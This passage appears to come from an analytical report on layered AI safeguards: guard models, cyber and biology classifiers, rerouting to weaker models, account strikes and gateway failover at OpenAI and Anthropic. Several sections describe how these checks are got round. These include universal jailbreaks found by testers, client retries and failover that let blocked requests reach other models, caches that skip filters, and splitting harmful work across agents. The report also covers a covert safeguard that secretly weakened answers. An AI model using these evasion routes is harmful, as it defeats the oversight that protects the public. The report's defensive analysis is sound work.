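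Alotaibi and colleagues then attacked the complete stack, which the table compares with its parts. The attack figures are averages over three runs on 100 harmful tasks, and the refusal figures come from 100 harmless requests.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| Six safeguards without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
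| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all of the stack's protection against the attacks. Adding the other six safeguards made no detectable difference to that protection but more than tripled the number of harmless requests refused. The full stack refused 23 harmless requests that no safeguard refused by itself.

Results for the separate safeguards also underestimated how often attacks would succeed against the stack. Without the guard model, 47% of the attacks succeeded against all six safeguards when the program attacked them one at a time, but 57% succeeded against the six together. In the earlier paper, which set the thresholds differently, the separate results overestimated the success rate. They predicted that 19% of attacks would succeed, but the program found no request that got past all six. Separate tests can help a developer choose which safeguards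 to combine, but neither version supports using them to predict how well the combination will work.

### The limit set by failures that every model shares

Shared failures also limit routers that choose between models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) defines $\beta$ as the share of questions that every available model gets wrong. A router, vote or cascade that returns one of the models' answers can be right on at most $1-\beta$ of the questions, because no model answers the rest correctly.

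Chen measured shared failures across 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so β, the share of problems that all models fail, was 5.2%. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time, so a perfect router could gain at most 11.2 percentage points.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. Suppose three filters each miss 50 of 100 attacks, and every pair misses 25 together, as independence would predict. All three might miss the same 25 attacks, or each filter might catch all 25 that the other two miss, so that no attack gets past all three. The miss rates for single filters and pairs are the same in both cases. On the mathematics problems, a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted a β of 2.3%, less than half the actual figure.

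The same reasoning applies to Yang's judges. With referrals counted as misses, the best judge missed 9.8% of the harmful actions. All four missed the same 3.4%, which is the lowest miss rate a perfect router could reach by picking one judge for each action. If it could also pick the rules, the limit would fall to 0.4%, since only two actions got past all five layers. Adding a different kind of safeguard lowers this limit much more than routing between similar judges could.

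Real routers may fall far short of the limit. Chen tested four learned routers on a pool of 15 models. The best one raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%, which could be due to chance, and two did worse than the best single model. The fourth was a language model that received a summary of each model's strengths, and it sent every question to the best single model.

Models from the same provider made slightly more similar errors than models from different providers. The average correlation was 0.53 within providers and 0.46 between them on a mix of easier questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on harder ones. This suggests that a router is at a small disadvantage if it defers to a model from the same provider rather than another provider's, though the models' errors overlap heavily in both cases.

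Chen measured correct answers, not safety. The size of β also depends on the kind of task. When 79 science questions were multiple-choice, almost every question had at least one model that got it right. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on the same 10. Judging whether to allow or block an action is more like multiple choice, so the figures for mathematics may not apply to it. An operator can measure β directly by running every candidate safeguard on the same labelled cases and counting the cases they all miss.

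### What a stack costs when nobody attacks

Most requests to a deployed system are harmless, but its stacked safeguards have to process them too. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how defences affect harmless use of agents that store memories of past conversations. An attacker can try to plant a false memory that the agent will later trust. The study tested four defences against this attack on five long, harmless conversations, with 255 questions about them, and ran each condition three times.

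Two of the defences were simple checks that never blocked anything and used no extra tokens. The third used a language model to judge whether each message looked suspicious before the agent stored anything from it. It increased the agent's token use by 1.5% and blocked 0.4% of messages. The fourth, a *reranker*, used the same language model to judge whether to trust each memory the agent retrieved. It increased token use by 3.0% and dropped 2.2% of the memories it checked. All four together increased token use by 4.5%, the sum of the separate increases.

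Because the agent retrieves ten memories for each question, the reranker's 2.2% false-alarm rate led it to withhold at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An annotator and Bhowmik reviewed 50 of the dropped memories and found no good reason for dropping 48 of them. Of those 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but dropping them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 3 cases. Overall accuracy did not detectably change, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed that the reranker was withholding good information.

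Combining the defences also caused a fault that none of them had alone. The code wrapped the defences around one another, which cut the reranker off from the stored memories and made it fail on every question. The fault was easy to notice because it crashed the program, and Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs. If the reranker had failed silently, it would have dropped nothing, and the stack would have looked better on harmless traffic than it was. Developers can guard against this by checking that each layer of the assembled stack still receives its input and returns a verdict.

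An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. However, the reranker test used GPT-4o mini to answer the questions, while the comparison without defences used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When Bhowmik separated the two changes, switching models accounted for 2.9 points and the reranker for 1.5, and neither could be distinguished from zero. Any test of a safeguard that defers to another model can mix up these two effects, even if the models have similar training. To separate them, the developer also needs to run the second model on the same requests without the safeguard.

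Bhowmik ran both model-based defences on the same model as the agent to keep the comparison fair. This is sensible for measuring cost, but it may weaken the defence, since a planted memory that misleads the agent may also mislead a check that uses the same model. The study included no attacks, so it didn't measure how often that would happen.

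## What developers document about rerouting flagged requests

Bhowmik could measure each defence in a test agent separately. Outsiders can't do that with commercial systems, so most of what they know about rerouting in practice comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described systems that pass a flagged request to a less capable model, and both have since changed their arrangements.

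### OpenAI's fallback from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.3-Codex is a model for long programming tasks that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a precaution the company took because it couldn't rule that capability out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes refusal training, a monitor, account penalties and verified access, and says some high-risk traffic goes to a less capable model. OpenAI's help page *Cyber Safety* identifies that model as GPT-5.2.

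OpenAI sorts security requests into three kinds and trained the model to handle each differently. The model should help fully with low-risk dual-use requests, which are educational or routine, though an attacker could also use the answers. It should leave the riskiest details out of its answers to high-risk dual-use requests, which involve things like complex exploitation techniques or large-scale scanning. It should refuse or defuse requests for harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or running malware on someone else's system.

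Like OpenAI's biology system, the monitor has two stages: a fast topic classifier and a reasoning model that sorts requests and answers into these kinds. The results can trigger rerouting, and they also count towards an account's strikes, which can lead to a warning, restricted access or a ban.

At launch, some of the checks applied to whole accounts, so a security researcher's ordinary requests could also go to GPT-5.2. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Only an early test version of the command-line program showed a notice when a request went to GPT-5.2, although the company promised notices in its other programs within days. Customers using the API, through which other software calls the model, could see in their logs which model had answered. Users could report a wrong flag with a feedback command, or verify their identity to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

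GPT-5.2 may be safer than GPT-5.3-Codex. It is less capable at cyberattacks, and one version of it, GPT-5.2-Thinking, followed OpenAI's cyber rules slightly more often in the company's tests.

However, the difference in capability may be small on short tasks. On a test of breaking into web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of the older model, 87%. The two tied on professional hacking puzzles. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the High level because it wasn't consistent enough across operations. The fallback therefore probably withholds more from someone running a long attack than from someone who needs help with a single step.

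### Published errors of OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the second stage, a reasoning model, on deliberately hard examples, including some that had fooled an earlier version. On these examples, the model caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have caught, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. For answers, it caught 88.8%, and 24.1% of its flags were correct.

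If the two stages performed this way on the same harmful prompts, the cascade would miss 10% at the first stage and 22.2% of the rest at the second, or about 30% in total. This estimate is probably too high for ordinary attacks, because an obviously malicious request is easier to recognise as being about cybersecurity, and the second stage's test left out easy cases. The figures also don't show how many ordinary users the monitor flags, since the share of correct flags depends on the mix of examples. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

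Testers found many ways past the reasoning model. In 1,375 hours, they submitted 21 attempts at a universal jailbreak, of which 6 worked on all six sample tasks and 14 more worked on at least four. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 confirmed cases that the reasoning model should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. With up to 200 attempts per task, it succeeded on about 78% of the tasks in a set that OpenAI supplied.

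OpenAI decided that the testers' jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release, partly because other safeguards backed up the reasoning model. This could be right. If every attempt with UK AISI's jailbreak had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%, and an ordinary account would probably be flagged many times before its first success. But the strikes would need to catch attackers whom the reasoning model misses, and they rely on that model's flags. OpenAI reports no test of the strikes and the model together.

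### Errors and suspended access in OpenAI's API

OpenAI's current rules for API customers describe blocking and suspension but no fallback to another model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, these rules apply to models the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Codex has separate safeguards.

When suspicious activity passes a certain threshold, the customer's software receives an error with the code "cyber_policy", and OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model. If the customer labels each of its users with an identifier, OpenAI can suspend just the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. Anyone who needs access back before the seven-day period ends can contact support. OpenAI gives no error rates, but it expects the checks to affect only a small portion of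 traffic and says they will sometimes flag legitimate research.

A false alarm does much more harm when it leads to a suspension than when it leads to a fallback. Suppose a hypothetical company serves 5,000 people through one account without user identifiers, and the monitor wrongly flags one of them. A fallback would give that person a weaker answer, but a suspension could leave all 5,000 without the model for a week. With identifiers, the same error would affect one person.

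For organisations with an agreement that OpenAI won't keep their data, the company also checks each request and can stop an answer partway through. This is probably because reviewers can't go back over unstored conversations, so the system has to act immediately on more of what it catches. Anthropic instead requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, according to its launch post for Claude Fable 5.

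### Escalation for sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Escalation, or moving a conversation to a stronger model, suits harms that take no special skill to cause, such as giving bad advice to someone in crisis.

False alarms also do less harm here than under a fallback. A user whose harmless message goes to a reasoning model may wait longer or dislike a change of model they didn't ask for, but they don't lose capability. OpenAI can therefore reasonably set a lower threshold for this kind of rerouting than for cyber requests.

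Evaluating rerouting would require both models' answers to the same conversations, including those the detector missed. Comparing rerouted conversations with the rest would be misleading, because the rerouted ones are more difficult by design.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback to Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a much broader fallback. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers in front of it. When these classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. Requests suspected of *distillation*, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one, also went to Opus 4.8.

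Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds a fourth trigger, work on developing frontier language models. Fable originally weakened its answers to such requests without telling the user, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback within two days.

Users get different information depending on the product. Anthropic's own apps display the notice described earlier, and users can choose to pause instead of switching. API customers get a refusal with a category such as "cyber" unless they have turned on the fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users can report a wrong flag through a feedback button. The conversation can continue before anyone rules on the report, so the report is more like feedback to the developer than an appeal.

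Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure measures inconvenience across all users and isn't an error rate. If 4% of sessions include a fallback and one session in 1,000 is harmful, then 97.5% of the sessions with a fallback are harmless, even if the classifiers catch every harmful session. The rate also varies widely between users. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, so the fallback would probably have affected the student with the toxin paper almost every time and a novelist only rarely.

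### How much the fallback withholds

Anthropic used ExploitBench to test how far its models can get towards a working attack on a browser component, a process the benchmark divides into 16 steps. With no safeguards, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs.

A successful fallback therefore leaves an attacker with a model that gets about half as far. The earlier arithmetic counted every harmful answer from the fallback model as harm that blocking would have prevented. Blocking would prevent much less harm here, because Opus 4.8 was already on general release and an attacker could have sent it the request directly. This makes fallback to a public model much easier to justify than fallback to a model attackers couldn't otherwise use.

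Rerouting a flagged request to a weaker model might still help an attacker if the stronger model has already done part of the work. On ExploitBench, the first flag came after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300, and Opus would then continue from whatever Fable had already found. Anthropic concludes that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but its system card omits Fable's cyber results, so readers can't check this for the two models combined. Somewhat reassuringly, the launch post reports that Fable made no progress on the company's cyber tests when the system blocked flagged requests without a fallback, but those tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards.

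*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that if a classifier stops Fable in the middle of an answer, the API keeps what Fable has written and Opus continues from there. A user with a harmless request therefore gets a complete answer, but if the request is harmful, Opus, the weaker model, might receive the part of the answer that it couldn't have written itself.

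Fable did better in tests of deliberate evasion than OpenAI's reasoning model, but the companies used different tasks and definitions of success, so the results don't show whose classifiers are better. Anthropic reported that participants in an external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. An outside partner sent Fable single-message requests for help with cyberattacks and found that it complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

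### Changes after Fable's launch

Three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

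Anthropic explains this as a *safety margin*. It deliberately sets the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. The fallback rate is therefore partly a policy choice. A successful jailbreak of the classifier also doesn't always produce a dangerous answer, so counts of jailbreaks are hard to interpret unless the developer reports what each one produced.

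In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that define permitted and restricted content, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's own testing. Questions about lab results or symptoms should now usually get an answer from Fable. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so the student would probably still get one.

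Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Better training can reduce both false alarms and misses, while a higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Either could reduce fallbacks, so outsiders can't tell from the 85% figure how much protection, if any, the change removed.

Anthropic also replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 as the model that receives flagged biology requests. This gives users a better answer when the classifier flags them wrongly, but it also gives more help to anyone it flags correctly. Later models have their own arrangements, which the table compiles from the system card and help pages, including Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

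| Model the user chose | Flagged cyber request | Flagged biology request | Frontier model development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | An Opus model, after the first two days | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, current rules | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |

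As models improve, a model that receives rerouted requests can also have some of its own requests rerouted. Opus 5 receives biology requests that Fable is not allowed to answer, but it is too capable to be allowed to answer some cyber requests, which go to Opus 4.8. A developer therefore has to choose a receiving model for each kind of harm and recheck that choice whenever a new model is added.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The new model is more capable at cyberattacks. Anthropic reports in its documentation that it widened the cyber safety margin but allowed users to search source code for vulnerabilities. It expects fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, but more than with Opus 5.

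### What a flag costs the user

After a fallback, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request remains in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. One false alarm can therefore send many later questions to the weaker model. Statistics that count sessions with a fallback don't measure how many questions were rerouted in each session.

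Customers may also pay for the blocked request. At launch, Anthropic charged nothing when a classifier stopped a request before Fable had written anything. It now bills for such requests if the biology, distillation or frontier development classifiers stopped them. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these categories had its lowest false alarm rates as of September 2026. Requests that the cyber classifier blocks before any output remain free. If a blocked request then goes to Opus, the customer pays for that answer too, with a credit for part of the cost of switching.

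The charge is a weak deterrent to a determined attacker. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. The testers who attacked Anthropic's earlier probe and classifier sent 198,000 queries. If every query had been that long and blocked before any output, the campaign would have cost about $2,000 at that price. That might discourage a hobbyist, but a state laboratory or a criminal group could easily afford it.

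### Verified access

Both companies offer another route for people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing software or planning to attack it. A classifier can't tell which from the words alone, so OpenAI also considers who is making the request.

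Individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies can apply for a whole team. Logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex had its full cyber capabilities by default, but those who frequently put it to high-risk use had to verify to keep them. Verified users still weren't allowed to take harmful actions, and OpenAI continued to monitor them.

Access has since become more specific. For the API, OpenAI now ties each Daybreak Blue approval to a particular person or service, organisation, model and product. It requires a separate approval, Daybreak Red, for specialist models. Anthropic runs one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for life sciences. Its cyber programme covers Opus 5 but not yet Opus 5.5, so a verified team may have to choose between the newer model and fewer restrictions.

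Verified users should have different thresholds because, by Bayes' rule, a monitor's flags are less often correct when harmful requests are rarer. In the earlier example, with 1 harmful request in 100, about 31% of the monitor's flags were correct. If only 1 request in 10,000 from verified users is harmful, about one flag in 220 is correct, and nearly all the interruptions affect legitimate work. Looser checks are then reasonable, provided that verification keeps attackers out. A stolen account would get the same looser checks, which is a good reason to keep monitoring verified users.

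### When client software retries a refusal

API customers can set up Anthropic's fallback in two ways. Anthropic's servers can rerun the request on Opus after a classifier blocks it, or the customer's own software can do this with a component that Anthropic supplies. According to Bricken and colleagues, that component checks for answers whose stop reason is "refusal" and retries those requests on the next model in a list, continuing down the list if that model refuses too.

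This rule doesn't distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, because both have the same stop reason. It can therefore undermine refusal training. Suppose Fable and the next model each answer 5% of 1,000 harmful requests that the classifiers have missed. Fable alone gives 50 harmful answers. If the software sends the 950 requests Fable refused to the next model, and the two models' failures are independent, that model gives about 48 more. The number would be lower if the models tended to fail on the same requests, because the second would then refuse more of what the first refused. A developer can avoid the problem by retrying only when the response includes a classifier category, although according to the guide this field is sometimes empty.

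When a classifier blocks one agent in an application that runs several, only that agent moves to Opus and the others stay on Fable. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but someone could split a harmful project into parts and lose Fable's help only on the parts that get flagged. A monitor has to cover all the agents together to catch this.

Developers can also lose track of which model answered. After one fallback, the server can send later turns straight to Opus without inserting a new marker in the text, so Bricken and colleagues tell developers to check the usage record for each turn. An application that logs only the model it requested will attribute Opus's answers to Fable, and any safety statistics based on those logs will mix the two models' results.

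### Filters, caches and failover in gateways

Many companies access models through a *gateway*, software that sits between their applications and several providers. A gateway may run its own filters and router, and may cache earlier answers. The order in which these run affects which checks a request gets.

The architecture diagram of *LLM Semantic Router*, an open-source system, shows checks for personal data and jailbreaks before the choice of model. A request that fails these checks goes no further. In the diagram, a request that matches a stored answer bypasses the security decision and gets that answer directly. The running software may be stricter, since a diagram leaves out details.

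If the software follows the diagram, an operator could tighten a filter and still serve a cached answer that the old filter allowed. The cache could also give an ordinary user an answer produced for a verified one. This kind of cache matches requests by meaning, so the new request needn't have the same wording. Operators can prevent both problems by running the input check before the cache lookup, keeping separate caches for each level of access, and emptying the cache after changing a filter.

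Gateways also switch models when a provider fails. This is usually called *failover*, although the gateway company Zuplo calls it a fallback. Zuplo's *Fallback Models* describes two triggers. One is a failed call, such as a server error or a timeout on the primary model (60 seconds by default). The other is a spending or usage limit, after which requests go to another model, usually a cheaper one. In both cases, the replacement can come from any provider.

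The replacement model may have quite different refusal training, which Zuplo's instructions don't mention. Suppose the primary model answers 5% of harmful requests and the replacement answers 30%. If outages send 1% of traffic to the replacement, the overall rate rises only to 5.25%. If the application reaches its usage limit each day and sends the last quarter of the day's traffic to the replacement, the rate rises to 11.25%. An attacker might be able to cause this by using up the limit. The operator may also have set the gateway's filter thresholds for the primary model, which could make them too lax for the replacement.

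Zuplo recommends placing the failover rule directly after the rule that picks the model, so the operator should test the filters with every model on the failover list and set the threshold each model needs. Zuplo enforces blocking budgets even on cached answers, and a customer who has exhausted one gets an error even when the cache holds a match. Operators could require that safety checks also apply to cached answers.

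Failover and safety rerouting can also interfere with each other. A Claude classifier block arrives with HTTP status 200, which normally means success, so a gateway that looks only for failed calls won't send the request elsewhere. OpenAI's "cyber_policy" response is an error. If it arrived with a status code that Zuplo treats as a temporary failure, the gateway could pass the blocked request to another company's model, defeating the block. Operators should test this with a simulated error before relying on either system.

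If Opus, the receiving model, is overloaded or over its rate limit, Anthropic's server-side fallback returns a refusal to the customer. OpenAI similarly recommends that customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions have the application deny an action if its review is unavailable. An ordinary failover rule instead keeps answering with whatever model it can reach, which is sensible for a recipe assistant but dangerous for an agent with access to a company's servers.

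### Figures that outsiders can't compare

OpenAI published the monitor's accuracy on hard examples, and Anthropic published the share of sessions with a fallback. One figure can't be converted into the other. To choose between the two designs, operators would need each system's miss rate on the same attacks and false alarm rate on the same ordinary work.

Independent figures are scarce. One outside project, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, sent harmless academic questions to Fable 5 and used Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so its rates may already be out of date. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for a working biologist's requests. It is harder for outsiders to measure how often classifiers miss harmful requests, because sending such requests could get their accounts suspended.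 Government institutes run these tests, but the results here come from the developers' summaries.

Developers also rarely report what happens when they remove one layer. Anthropic comes closest by comparing Mythos 5 without safeguards with Fable 5, which shows how much capability the classifiers remove for users who aren't trying to evade them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. OpenAI's testers attacked a coding model with the reasoning monitor attached, but the company doesn't report how many of the 132 missed cases the strikes would have caught later, or how many the fallback would have made less harmful.

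Developers could answer these questions by running the same attacks against the model alone, the model with its monitor, and the full system with fallback and account penalties. They could publish the three success rates without revealing the attacks.

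## Reports of wrong flags, hidden changes and disturbed tests

Users and independent testers have found problems with rerouting that the developers' figures don't cover. Their reports come from people who noticed something wrong and wrote about it, so they are better evidence that such problems exist than of how common they are.

### A switch that a Codex user found in the logs

On the afternoon of 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a paying user noticed that the model had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The user's post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), includes the log entry. The report is consistent with OpenAI's own account that most versions of Codex gave no notice of a switch at launch.

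The log doesn't show why the switch happened. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, writing under a post by usefulposter, claimed that an OpenAI bug had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. The commenter quoted an OpenAI passage, but it describes the safeguards in general and doesn't confirm the bug.

In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) advises users who suspect they were wrongly flagged to report it, send a trivial test request, and check which model answered. This test works if the system reroutes every request from the account. If the system checks each request separately, as OpenAI planned, the trivial request will reach the stronger model even if real requests go to the weaker one. Users should therefore check the logs of their real requests.

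Vaughan also suggests rewording prompts that sound like security work. This is reasonable advice for someone with a harmless request, but attackers do the same, so rewording after a flag is weak evidence of a user's intent.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The Codex user could at least look up which model had answered. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened some answers without switching to another model, so users could not have detected the weakening from the model's name in a log.

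Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page system card, published with the model on Tuesday 9 June. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing chips for machine learning or building systems that train a model across many machines. According to the original wording, which Willison quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, users would not see the safeguard and Fable would not fall back to another model.

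According to technical details that the blogger thezvi quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, add a *steering vector* (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or use fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. The company estimated that these changes would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

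Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would also hold back the developers most willing to break those terms.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. By the end of Wednesday, Anthropic had apologised and announced that it would visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It revised the system card on Thursday.

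The revised card also describes early prototypes of the original method, in which altering the model while it ran caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company reports that the released version didn't increase that distress. Still, the prototypes show that a hidden intervention can cause faults its developer didn't intend, and a user who doesn't know about it may spend hours looking for the fault in their own code.

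### Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard

Anthropic explained its choice in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Hiding the safeguard allowed it to target requests more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false alarms. The company now called this "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson told Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users might see more false alarms while Anthropic refined its classifiers.

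A visible safeguard helps attackers because they learn from each notice that a wording has failed. If 5% of rewordings get past a narrow classifier, an attacker who sees a notice after every failure needs about 20 attempts on average and knows when one has worked. Without notices, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is any good, and testing advice on training a model may require an expensive training run. A developer who makes the safeguard visible may therefore have to widen the classifier until very few rewordings work, and a wider classifier also flags more legitimate requests.

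This argument is sound, but hiding the changes probably gave only modest protection. Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, so a rival laboratory could compare Fable's answers with those of other models. Large laboratories, the most likely targets, can afford such comparisons much more easily than university researchers.

Outsiders also couldn't check the claim that the classifier raised few false alarms. People who got a weakened answer by mistake didn't know it, so a lack of complaints would not have been evidence that the classifier was accurate.

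A hidden false alarm can also do much more harm than a visible one. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects 10 people, who each lose 20 hours to bad advice, while a visible one wrongly affects 200 people, who each lose five minutes switching tools. The first group loses 200 hours in total, while the second, though 20 times larger, loses about 17.

### The critics' case

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without its user's knowledge is "categorically misaligned". Once users know that a developer secretly weakens some answers, they can't tell whether a poor answer is a mistake or a deliberate limit. That doubt applies to many more requests than the 0.03% Anthropic expected to affect.

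Critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model. A researcher who tested how well Fable designs training systems might have unknowingly measured the effect of the safeguard instead of the model's ability. This could also have affected safety research. Anthropic considered Fable's ability to speed up AI development risky enough to restrict, and an outside test of that ability would have given too low a result.

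Users also couldn't appeal, or even report a wrong flag, because they didn't know that the system had flagged them.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told followers that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes a similar complaint from Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. Making the fallback visible doesn't address this objection. Willison welcomed that change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

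Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, joked that Fable would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic says the restriction covers only frontier model development and expects no effect on the vast majority of AI research, which suggests that Alzheimer's research would not be affected. But Alzheimer's researchers could not check this while the safeguard was hidden.

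### Wrong flags in biology and coding

The visible safeguards drew complaints the same week. The Understanding AI article reports that when Fable was asked "What is protein?" the day after launch, the system switched to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Silicon Canals reported that the biology classifiers also sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer to Opus. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

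In August, Anthropic confirmed that it had intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The protein question was harmless, so flagging it was a false alarm, but the classifier was working much as Anthropic had intended. Readers of a user's report can't tell whether a broad policy or a faulty classifier caused the flag unless the developer publishes the policy.

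For cybersecurity, Anthropic did publish one after Fable's return in July. It lists debugging, secure coding and log analysis as benign and describes any blocks on them as probable false positives, so a programmer whose debugging request goes to Opus 4.8 has probably had a false alarm. Anthropic intends to block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Low-risk tasks that could serve attack or defence, such as scanning public systems, fall between these two groups. Anthropic expects to allow many of them but still blocks "a large fraction" as a safety margin.

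Anthropic added a stricter cyber classifier for Fable 5's return, which made that false alarm more common, as the company had warned. The news aggregator AInauten, in *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, reported that Fable's overall score on a benchmark it calls Apex Sway was about 10 points lower than in June. The drop was largest on observability tasks, which involve working out what a running system is doing. The figure is second-hand, and other changes to the model or the test could explain some of the drop.

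Some flags may have little to do with what the user asked. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes a user's report that the names of connected tools and words in an application's standing instructions could trigger the classifier. An application sends this text with every request, so a single tool name could cause repeated false alarms for one customer while barely changing the average false-alarm rate. This account is also second-hand, but it is plausible because Anthropic's checks cover connected services as well as the user's message. Hyrax also notes that if a company's security policy approves only Fable 5, a fallback to Opus could break that policy even if the answer is just as good.

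These complaints don't show how common wrong flags are, because a low rate and a high rate could both produce many angry posts. Suppose Fable handled 10 million sessions in its first week. Wrong flags in 0.1% of them would affect 10,000 sessions, and wrong flags in 5% would affect 500,000.

Misses seldom appear in this kind of evidence, because a person who gets dangerous help has good reason to keep quiet. User complaints therefore mostly push developers to loosen their safeguards. But Anthropic tightened its classifier in response to the one miss that Amazon's researchers reported, although it acknowledged that many users already found the safeguards too broad.

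### Why published fallback rates differ

Press accounts give rates from 0.03% to 100%, but they measure different things. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected several of these rates from independent testers. The table adds Anthropic's figures.

| Rate | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | Traffic affected by the original hidden safeguard | Anthropic's estimate |
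| Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggers, on average | Anthropic |
| About 8% | Tasks in a collection of ten tests | Artificial Analysis, a testing company |
| 9% | Questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | The Batch |
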